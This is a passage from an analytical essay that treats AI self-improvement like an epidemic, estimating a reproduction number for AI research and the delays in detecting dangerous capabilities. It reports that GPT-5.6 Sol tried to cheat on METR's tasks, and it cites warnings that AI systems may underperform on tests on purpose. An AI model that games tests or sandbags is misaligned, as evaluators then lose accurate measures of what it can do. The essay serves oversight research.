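Exponential growth is also possible when R is below 1, if developers keep increasing their inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Under those conditions, a late evaluation would still find a more capable system, but most of the growth would have come from spending rather than from the capability that the first evaluation missed.

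### How growth slows

As immunity spreads through an evenly mixed population, R falls in proportion to the share of people who are still susceptible. Burtsev's main scenarios use almost the same formula:

R = aχ × (1 − x)/2

Here capability, x, runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current research paradigm (the present family of methods). The remaining headroom, 1 − x, corresponds to the susceptible share of a population. In these scenarios, χ also rises, from 0.5 today towards 1, as AI takes on more of the development process. R can therefore rise before it falls, unlike in an epidemic, where immunity only lowers it.

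With a = 3, R starts at 0.75 because σ starts at 2, not 1 as in the earlier example. R passes 1 when capability has covered about 11% of the distance to the limit, peaks at 1.06, and drops below 1 again at about 30%. Burtsev places AGI at 50% and ASI at 80%, so self-amplification ends well before capability reaches either level. Even when R is at its peak, a small gain would take more than six years to double.

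The table shows how the outcome depends on a. The highest R in each row follows from the formula, and the other figures are Burtsev's simulation results.

| Gain, a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

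Feedback matters a great deal even without self-amplification. In the second row, R never exceeds 0.18, yet ASI arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. Gains fade rather than grow when R is below 1, but the feedback can still be dangerous.

Burtsev set the 24-year baseline to match surveys of expert opinion and chose the other values to show different kinds of behaviour, so none of these dates is a forecast. The limit is also an assumption, because nobody knows how many improvements remain to be found, whereas epidemiologists know roughly how many people live in a country. A new architecture or training method could raise the limit and start another period of self-amplifying growth, much as a variant that evades immunity can restart an epidemic.

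Cunningham and colleagues describe two other ways an acceleration could fade into what they call a growth spurt. First, AI may improve only part of the training process. If two steps each use half of the computing and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, the total still falls only by about half. Second, some steps can improve only up to a fixed limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

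Shortages of human researchers, good training data or computing power for experiments could also weaken the loop. Computing power may be the most serious constraint, because AI that proposes ten times as many experiments helps little if there are no chips to run them on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs.

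Epidemics often slow before many people are immune, because people notice the danger and keep their distance. AI progress usually prompts the opposite reaction. More capable systems bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data and so for further progress. Political resistance can still slow this growth. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

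### Speed-ups inside AI companies

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Writing code is also only part of the work. If coding takes half of a project's time, making it eight times as fast makes the whole project about 1.8 times as fast, and even making it instant would only double the project's speed.

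In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

The largest number comes from a small test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, in which Claude must speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and should not be read as a speed-up of real training. It is better evidence of how quickly Claude improved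 at this type of task.

All these figures measure speed or capability, not R, which depends on how much additional research the next improvement in AI brings. Suppose an AI system made every researcher at a company four times as productive, but further improvements to the system had no effect on research. The company would advance faster, but R would be zero.

Some of Anthropic's less striking observations are more informative about χ. Claude produced so much code that human review became a bottleneck, and employees had more ideas than the company could pursue. In one project, Claude agents worked on using a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for about a week. But the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic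 sells, so much of the gain did not carry over to a successor system.

Studies by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, have found much smaller effects. As Cunningham and colleagues note, METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers. A later METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks these estimates are too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In METR's May 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

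The studies and Anthropic's poll are hard to compare because the trial used AI tools from early 2025, while Anthropic's staff had newer models and could reorganise their work around them. Still, METR's experiments are the only evidence here that does not depend on people estimating their own productivity, and their results are good reason to treat the fourfold figure as an upper estimate.

### A rough estimate of R

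Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to estimate how far AI research is from the threshold. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They assumed that 1% more research effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. An efficiency gain of about 15% adds one point to the index, so the loop keeps going only if one additional point raises research effort by about 15%.

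Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point raised it by about 9%, which is below the threshold and corresponds to an R of about 0.56.

This is the nearest thing to a measurement of R, and it's fragile. The table changes one assumption at a time.

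| Assumption | Implied R |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 0.56 |
| Productivity doubled instead of quadrupling | 0.28 |
| The whole fourfold rise came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.1 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.2 |

A twofold gain is the top of the range in METR's survey, so the second row is quite plausible. The third row is extreme, but Cunningham and colleagues believe that recent points have each added more than earlier ones did. The tenfold rate in the last row is an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which they list but do not use.

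Other corrections would lower R. The poll asked about individual output, but research also depends on chips, so total research effort must have risen less than fourfold. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency is not improving faster to match, each unit of effort now yields less.

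R is probably below 1, because the known biases mostly make the estimate too high. But the estimate is close enough to 1 that a rise above 1 could go unnoticed for some time. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Research judgement

People have kept their advantage over AI longest in deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this skill with eight unpublished AI research problems. The AI under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on a single chip. Twenty-four experienced researchers worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard for comparison.

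Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a given score and the AI needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (1.7 to 5.0).

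Only one of the two trends in these experiments accelerated. Its doubling time fell from 14 months to 3, as one might expect if research were becoming self-amplifying. The other trend, the quality of the final result relative to the expert's, regardless of the computing time used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Newer models reached a given standard much sooner, but their final results improved no faster than before.

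The multiplier shows how capable each model is, not how much that model contributed to the next one. It therefore measures speed too. More training compute or a change in training methods could have produced the same break in the trend, and the recent doubling time is estimated from less than a year of models.

The results are still relevant to a, the potential gain. A model with a multiplier of 2 gets as much out of a chip as an expert would in twice the time, which could ease the shortage of computing for experiments. How much this would help in a company is uncertain, because the TasteVal problems come with fast, reliable scoring and real research often does not. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

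They also looked for original ideas in 540 solutions that AI models had submitted. Most used established recipes or combined known components, some modified a component, and none contained an invention. The human experts did not invent anything either, so the comparison does not show that people are more original. The results suggest that progress so far has come from searching efficiently among known methods. Progress could slow once the best combinations run out, which in Burtsev's terms would be a rise in σ.

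### Is progress as a whole speeding up?

If AI were making research much faster, a company's models should improve faster than their earlier trend. Anthropic estimates that the time horizon now doubles about every four months, down from seven, but its three examples do not show an acceleration by themselves. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of 12 hours a year after that. In these examples, the time horizon doubled about every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second.

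In its October 2026 safety report for a new model, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own progress. But less than two months later, the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). By recursive self-improvement, he meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

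The two statements can both be true. As research gets harder, a company needs increasing effort to keep improving at a steady rate, and AI may now supply much of that extra effort. AI's contribution would then be large even though the trend had not changed. Kavukcuoglu's remark is also about help with development, which can be considerable even when R is well below 1. Frequent releases do not prove faster progress, since a company can release smaller improvements more often.

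Neither statement gives a value for R. The October finding concerns speed. One would expect a lack of speed-up if R were below 1, but progress would look much the same if R had just risen slightly above 1.

### What a direct measurement would need

Measuring R requires showing how an increase in AI capability affects later research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomised trials in which some researchers work with a more capable model than others. Such trials could estimate the gain from the better model, but it would take longer to establish how much of that gain reaches the next generation of models. Cunningham and colleagues also ask AI companies to publish how much of their research budget they spend on people, on experiments and on running AI systems. No public figures exist for the last of these.

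Outsiders may see less of this work in future. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who have better access to the evidence but also a stake in the outcome.

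## How late can a test of AI capability be?

The harm from a missed research capability can grow with the detection delay, and in AI testing that delay has several parts. Part of it comes before anyone runs a test, because evaluators test at intervals and companies use new models internally before outsiders get access. Running the test and analysing the results take more time. Even a prompt test can miss the ability if the evaluator has not drawn out everything the model can do or if no task is hard enough. These delays can overlap, so the total can be less than their sum.

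### The gap between tests

Suppose an evaluator tests a company's best model every six months, and a new model crosses the level of concern just after a test. By the next test, a time horizon that doubles every seven months has grown by a factor of 2^(6/7), or 1.8. One that doubles every four months has grown by 2^(6/4), or 2.8. Starting from 16 hours, the time horizon reaches 29 hours in the first case and 45 in the second. If the crossing is equally likely at any point between tests, the average delay is three months, during which the time horizon grows by a factor of 1.3 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

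Six months is a realistic gap for a broad assessment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk assessment exercises in 2026, one from February to March and the other from August to October. METR measures time horizons more often. Between March 2025 and May 2026, its public list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, never went more than eleven weeks without a new model. But METR doesn't have the staff to test everything, and the list had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

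The delay also depends on what an evaluator has to find. AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold for research automation in the version of Anthropic's framework that took effect in July 2026. The threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It also requires that AI automation be a plausible cause of the speed-up, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

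A threshold defined by speed takes time to confirm. If the pace of progress doubled overnight, an average over the past year would be only 50% higher after six months and would take twelve months to double. Anthropic's wording reduces this delay by letting the company act on the progress it expects before it has a full record.

According to Cotra, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at Anthropic had progressed about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably in large part because of AI automation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had just written in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks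 Anthropic had already met it. That is plausible but not certain, because the lower part of the range is below a doubling. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If the acceleration began in October 2025, the public learned of it about a year later. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. The finding is about speed, so it does not by itself show that R, the reproduction number for AI research, is above 1.

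OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July for the launch of three models, reports that none of them reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. Google DeepMind's finding in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly also came in a report on a new model. Reports tied to launches appear only as often as companies launch models, and they may reveal little about stronger models that only staff can use.

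### From a test run to a published result

Anthropic's staff were already using Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, when the company polled them about it. METR tested an early version for a limited period that month, according to the news site The Decoder. METR published the result on 8 May, five to ten weeks after the test. With a doubling time of four months, the time horizon grows by roughly a quarter to a half during that delay.

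METR waits until a model is public before it publishes a time horizon, which can account for part of such a delay. The test itself also takes one to two weeks or more, by METR's estimate. METR first tries the model on a small set of tasks and chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. These could finish in a day, but METR has to restart runs when tasks or computers fail. Several people then check the runs that look like cheating and decide how to score them.

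Judging a company's safety argument can take longer than scoring a test. In a risk report dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate in a review published on 8 May. For example, the report's staff survey had too small a sample, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field.

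When the review came out, the conclusion was about an older model. METR added its result for the stronger Mythos Preview to its public list the same day. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. An evaluator who looks only for full automation will recognise such a speed-up late, however good the tests are.

### Failing to draw out an ability

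A capable model can do badly on a test if it has unsuitable tools or too little computing time. If a poor set-up halves the measured time horizon, the evaluator recognises the crossing one doubling time late, which is four or seven months in the example above.

Cheating also makes a model's true ability hard to judge, because an evaluator can't tell from an attempt to cheat whether the model could have done the task honestly. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model tried to cheat on some tasks. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. With a doubling time of four months, the lowest and highest of these estimates differ by about 18 months of progress. METR does not consider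 any of them a robust measurement.

### A budget too small for the hardest tasks

Harder tasks cost more to run, so an evaluator who is short of money may drop the hardest ones, which matter most. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates how much this delays detection. It uses METR's data to predict the ability of AI systems every three months from 2025 to 2030, with a time horizon (the task length at which a system has a 50% chance of success) that doubles about every seven months. At each date, the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, following a logistic curve.

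Bova found in the same data that doubling the length of a task typically doubled the cost of having an AI system attempt it. A full evaluation covers all lengths from tasks the system completes 90% of the time to tasks it completes 10% of the time. If the budget is too small, the simulated evaluator drops the longest tasks first. Because cost is proportional to length, Bova's formula for the hardest task that remains simplifies to:

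longest affordable task = shortest task + budget share × (longest task in the full evaluation − shortest task)

The threshold to detect is a time horizon of 2^20 seconds, or 291 hours. Bova describes this as roughly two weeks, which is correct if the work continues 24 hours a day. A person working 40 hours a week would take more than seven weeks.

The simulation compares two ways of detecting the crossing. The first imitates ordinary benchmarks by adding up the success rates at each level of difficulty, with more weight on harder levels. It registers a crossing when the score reaches 62.5, about what a system exactly at the threshold would get on the full evaluation. The second is METR's method, which fits a logistic curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

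The fitted curve detected the crossing promptly even when the budget was much too small. The weighted score worked well only with close to the full budget. With less money, it detected the crossing late, and the smaller the budget, the more likely it was to miss the crossing for the entire period.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose an evaluation has tasks of five lengths, from 73 to 1,165 hours, each double the one before. A task's difficulty is the number of doublings it takes to get from one second to the task's length, so the difficulties run from 18 to 22. A model at the threshold completes 90%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of the tasks at each length, from shortest to longest. The evaluator multiplies each success rate by the difficulty, adds up the results, and uses the total, 47.9, as the alarm score. The last column of the table assumes a doubling time of seven months.

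| Longest tasks kept | Share of full cost | Highest possible score | Score of a model at the threshold | Delay before the score reaches 47.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,165 hours | 100% | 100 | 47.9 | None |
| 583 hours | 48% | 78 | 45.7 | 1 month |
| 291 hours | 23% | 57 | 40.5 | 5.5 months |
| 146 hours | 10% | 37 | 30.5 | Never detected |

Dropping the hard tasks removes points that the model would have earned, but the alarm score stays the same. In the last row, even a perfect model cannot reach the alarm score. The curve can still be fitted without the hard tasks. The model succeeds nine times for every failure on 73-hour tasks, and three times on 146-hour tasks. If the ratio of successes to failures falls to a third again with the next doubling in task length, it is one to one at 291 hours, a success rate of 50%.

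The simulation favours the fitted curve because the simulated systems follow exactly the kind of curve that the method assumes. Bova also gave every system the same slope, although the slopes in METR's data varied considerably. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the shape of the curve on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose by nearly the same amount with each doubling of task length. Extending the curve from tasks of several hours is therefore safer than extending it from tasks of a few minutes, which could mislead badly, but the pattern may not hold for tasks of several weeks.

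Bova's simulation leaves out other delays. The simulated evaluator gets results at once and always draws out everything a system can do. Recent progress has also been faster than the seven-month doubling time the simulation assumes. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hour and a half in early 2025, a time horizon that doubles every seven months reaches 291 hours only in 2029. So when the simulated evaluator never detects a crossing, that crossing may have happened only a year or so before the simulation ends.

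### Short delays can hide missed crossings

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) had earlier modelled an evaluator who does not extrapolate. The evaluator ranks tests by the level of danger they indicate, from 0 to 10, and estimates the AI system's level as the highest one it demonstrates. Tests above the system's true level always fail, and tests at or below it may not reveal what the system can do. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate, k, then once the system is y levels past the threshold, the chance that the evaluator has still not detected that it crossed the threshold is e^(−k × y).

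In their example, the threshold is level 5 and danger rises by one level per time step. They compared a high detection rate with one a quarter as high. They then lowered both rates to 0.1 for levels above 6, to represent evaluators running out of resources to build harder tests.

| Testing | Average delay, if detected | Chance of never detecting the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| High rate at all levels | 0.5 steps | Almost zero |
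| Low rate at all levels | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| High rate up to level 6, very little above | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
| Low rate up to level 6, very little above | 1.27 steps | About 40% |

The average delay is shorter in the last row than in the second, although the testing is worse, because the average includes only detected crossings, and many of those that would have taken longest to detect were missed. Short delays are therefore weak evidence of good testing unless the number of missed crossings is also known.

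When the threshold was above level 6, where there was little testing, the chance of missing the crossing rose to more than 80%. With the threshold back at level 5, concentrating the tests above level 6 delayed detection by about one step and led evaluators to badly underestimate the danger in the meantime. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between harder tests and tests close to the current estimate of what AI can do.

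All these numbers are illustrative. The model excludes false positives, so it can't show the harm from too many alarms. Bova and colleagues do warn that staff with a tight deadline may dismiss the first signs of danger as false positives and focus on justifying the dismissal. They also warn that dangerous capabilities will be harder to test for if AI systems have incentives to underperform.

### METR runs out of hard tasks

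METR can extrapolate from its fitted curve, but it still needs tasks that models fail. As the newsletter Understanding AI explains, METR brackets a model's ability between easy tasks that the model can do and hard ones that it can't. The larger task set that METR (2026) released in January already contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not complete.

The estimates soon became very imprecise. Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and described this as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". In May, METR added a notice to its public list that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

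At a doubling time of four months, the interval for Mythos Preview covers almost 11 months of progress, and the one for Opus 4.6 covers almost 15. An evaluator with a 40-hour threshold could not have told whether either model had crossed it. This qualifies Bova's encouraging result for the fitted curve, because without enough hard tasks the method may be right on average but too imprecise to judge a single model.

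Small choices in the analysis also matter more near the ceiling. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting an error in its statistical model had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in estimates of how long the tasks take people, if it were as large as the typical difference between two people, would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That equals about five months of progress at a doubling time of four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so evaluators know the growth rate of the time horizon much more precisely than the date it crosses a particular level.

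### Longer tasks, six months later

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results from a new task set that included much longer tasks. METR published it on 20 November 2026, about six and a half months after the notice that its measurements had become unreliable above 16 hours. A time horizon that doubles every four months triples in that time. AI capability had grown faster than the capacity to test it, just as COVID-19 infections had grown faster than American laboratories' capacity to test for them in February 2020.

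METR had other evidence in the meantime. It judged GPT-5.6 Sol partly from benchmark results that OpenAI shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and in September it published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. But an evaluator who relies on a past trend assumes the trend will continue, and so may miss the acceleration that automated research could cause.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that with the new tasks, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete work that takes a person about a week. The time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows 3.2-fold during a six-month gap between tests.

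Time horizons may greatly overstate what AI can do in ordinary research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current rate, so an evaluator who relied on the extrapolation could raise the alarm that much too early. The comparison does not test METR's direct measurements, but METR says that its tasks are much tidier than most paid work. Unlike many real projects, they have clear instructions and a computer can score them.

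METR's November update also included tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Current models still fail at these tasks, so the tasks can be used to detect improvement that easier tests would miss. But METR's researchers had to judge the proposed evaluations themselves, which is slower than having a computer check the answers.

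## Which lessons of epidemic surveillance carry over to AI capability assessment?

Even a good test of AI capability can come months after the capability appears, so evaluators have to allow for the delay. Governments faced the same problem in 2020, because hospital admissions lagged infections. A government that waited until wards were full would run out of beds, so it had to act while many were still empty. The number of empty beds it needed at that point depended on how quickly infections were doubling.

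### An alarm level below the dangerous level

The alarm level is the measured level at which an observer has promised to act. If countermeasures are to work by the time a capability becomes dangerous, the observer has to set it at:

alarm level = dangerous level × 2^(−delay/T)

T is the doubling time, and the delay is the detection delay plus the response delay. The formula is the outbreak-size formula solved for the starting level.

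Suppose an evaluator tests every six months, so a capability that crosses the alarm level waits three months on average for the next test. Testing and review take two months, and building safeguards takes another three. Over these eight months, a capability that doubles every four months grows fourfold, so the alarm should be set at a quarter of the dangerous level. If it doubles every two months, it grows sixteenfold, and the alarm should be set at a sixteenth. Planning for the average wait is also somewhat risky, because a capability that crosses the alarm level just after a test waits the full six months. The total delay is then 11 months, which lowers the alarm level from 25% to 15% of the dangerous level for a doubling time of four months.

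*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes that development should halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months. If two months is the dangerous level and the time horizon doubles every four months, the eight-month delay means the alarm would have to be set at two weeks. On METR's November tasks, the best models could already do about a week's work, one doubling below that level. If the time horizon doubled every two months, the alarm would have to be set at under four days, which the models would already have passed.

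The table shows what happens when the evaluator gets the doubling time wrong. The delay is eight months in every case, and every percentage is a share of the dangerous level.

| Doubling time assumed | Alarm level | Level when safeguards work, if T is really 7 months | If T is really 4 months | If T is really 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 45% | 100% | 181% | 725% |
| 4 months | 25% | 55% | 100% | 400% |
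| 2 months | 6% | 14% | 25% | 100% |

An evaluator who assumes a doubling time of four months when it is actually two will not have safeguards ready until capability reaches four times the dangerous level. With the opposite mistake, the safeguards are ready eight months early. When the doubling time T is uncertain, it is safer to use a value near the short end of the range and accept some early alarms.

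Errors of this size are realistic. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gave a doubling time of roughly seven months in a 2026 report, while METR's November results gave 3.6 months. An evaluator who relied on the first figure when the second was right would have safeguards ready at 2.1 times the dangerous level. Forecasters have made similar mistakes. According to Clark in *Import AI 448*, Ajeya Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR measured 12 hours, and Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. Starting from 12 hours, the old forecast implied one doubling in ten months, while the new one implies a doubling about every 3.3 months.

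The doubling time can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the growth rate of Epoch's capability index rose 90% in April 2024, and that the growth rate of METR's time horizon rose 40% in October 2024. If AI research becomes self-amplifying, the doubling time may shorten during the delay. Suppose the alarm comes when the capability is at 25% of the dangerous level, the next doubling takes four months, and each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before. Eight months after the alarm, the capability would be about 36% above the dangerous level.

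Epidemic alarms can be set against a known limit, such as the number of hospital beds, but nobody knows the time horizon at which AI research becomes dangerous. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* argues that any early warning system depends on a model that predicts outcomes. If the dangerous time horizon is half what the evaluator assumes, the alarm comes one doubling time late.

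A low alarm level has a practical advantage, because evaluators can measure lower levels more reliably. For a dangerous level of 40 hours, the alarm would have been at 10 hours. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview was too wide to show whether the model had passed 40 hours, but nearly all of it lay above 10.

### Growth as well as level

When epidemiologists do not know what level of a disease is normal, they watch for growth. AI evaluators can likewise watch for growth in capability when they do not know what level is dangerous. In its April 2026 safety report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced an index of its models' overall capability. The index uses results from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks to put both on one scale, so the company can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic fits one straight line to the earlier scores of its best models and another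 to the later scores, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means progress has become twice as fast.

The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break between the lines. Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the doubling of pace that its threshold requires. Staff said in interviews that they had made the main advances without significant help from AI. The company also pointed out that the slope up to a new model reflects the tools people had while they were building it. The new model's contribution to research appears only in the scores of its successors, just as new infections appear only later in the number of deaths.

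The next readings were hard to interpret. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 1.0 points above the old trend, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, those leads equal about one month and five months of progress. Opus 4.7 was the weaker model, so its score could not show whether the best models were still improving faster than the old trend. IFP notes that Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August. Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch's but added many internal benchmarks, and says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks.

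In July Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold either. But if METR was right in October that AI had helped to double Anthropic's pace, the bend that Anthropic saw in April was an early sign of a real acceleration. Watching growth gave an earlier signal, but it took another six months for METR to attribute much of the acceleration to AI.

More frequent capability readings would help, since the old trend rested on only eight models. Officials who count cases daily get four readings per doubling when an outbreak doubles every four days, while a company that finishes a leading model every two months gets two if capability doubles every four months. Testing models during training would add more readings. Anthropic also recalculated the index using only the data available at each past release, to check whether every new model had at first looked like a break in the trend.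 Other evaluators could use this check to estimate how often a growth alarm would be false.

Anthropic treats a steady trend as good evidence that AI is not accelerating progress. But the trend alone does not show that the feedback is weak, and the same is true of Google DeepMind's steady progress.

### Signals that fail in different ways

Measurements support each other better when they have different weaknesses, as English hospital deaths and antibody surveys did. The second round of negative Ebola tests in Bunia had the same blind spot as the first. AI benchmarks often share a weakness because most consist of tasks that a computer can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up in the same way, so agreement among several coding benchmarks may be little better evidence than a single benchmark.

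Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI research automation and its oversight, drawn from experiments, staff surveys, daily operations and company accounts. Capability tests can give early signals, and the most informative are controlled comparisons of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks. If AI alone does best, the company could hand over that work. If mixed teams do best, people still add something, but what they add depends on how the experiment lets them work with the AI.

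Most of the other metrics measure automation that has already happened. Software could record how researchers divide their time between writing code, designing experiments, instructing AI and checking its work. A shift towards instructing and checking would be strong evidence of automation. Computing records could show how much of its capacity a company uses to run AI for its own staff. Comparing that with the capacity it uses for customers helps to distinguish automation from ordinary growth.

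| Metric | Timing | Who could collect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Early | Companies and outside research groups | Expensive, and human results are hard to repeat |
| Computing needed to reach a fixed score | During or after a speed-up | Companies, or outsiders with published results | Does not show what caused the gain |
| Researchers' use of time | Late | Companies, with software from outside developers | Privacy, and time spent is a poor measure of output |
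| Division of computing power | Late | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments; outsiders can make rough estimates | Commercially sensitive, and companies may use different categories |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Late | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments | Also rises with larger training runs or chip prices |
| Number of researchers | Late | Companies, or outsiders using public profiles | May rise until automation is nearly complete |

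The timing column is a rough guide. Hiring may keep rising while the remaining tasks still need people, because those people become more valuable. Chan and colleagues also warn that one human task, such as choosing the direction of research, could hold up progress after AI has taken over nearly everything else. Automating that last task might speed up progress dramatically while changing these metrics only slightly, so late signals cannot replace early ones.

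Another of their metrics comes close to measuring detection delay directly. A company would take random samples of AI-written code and analyses, and record which had defects and how long people took to find them. If that time grew, oversight would be falling behind.

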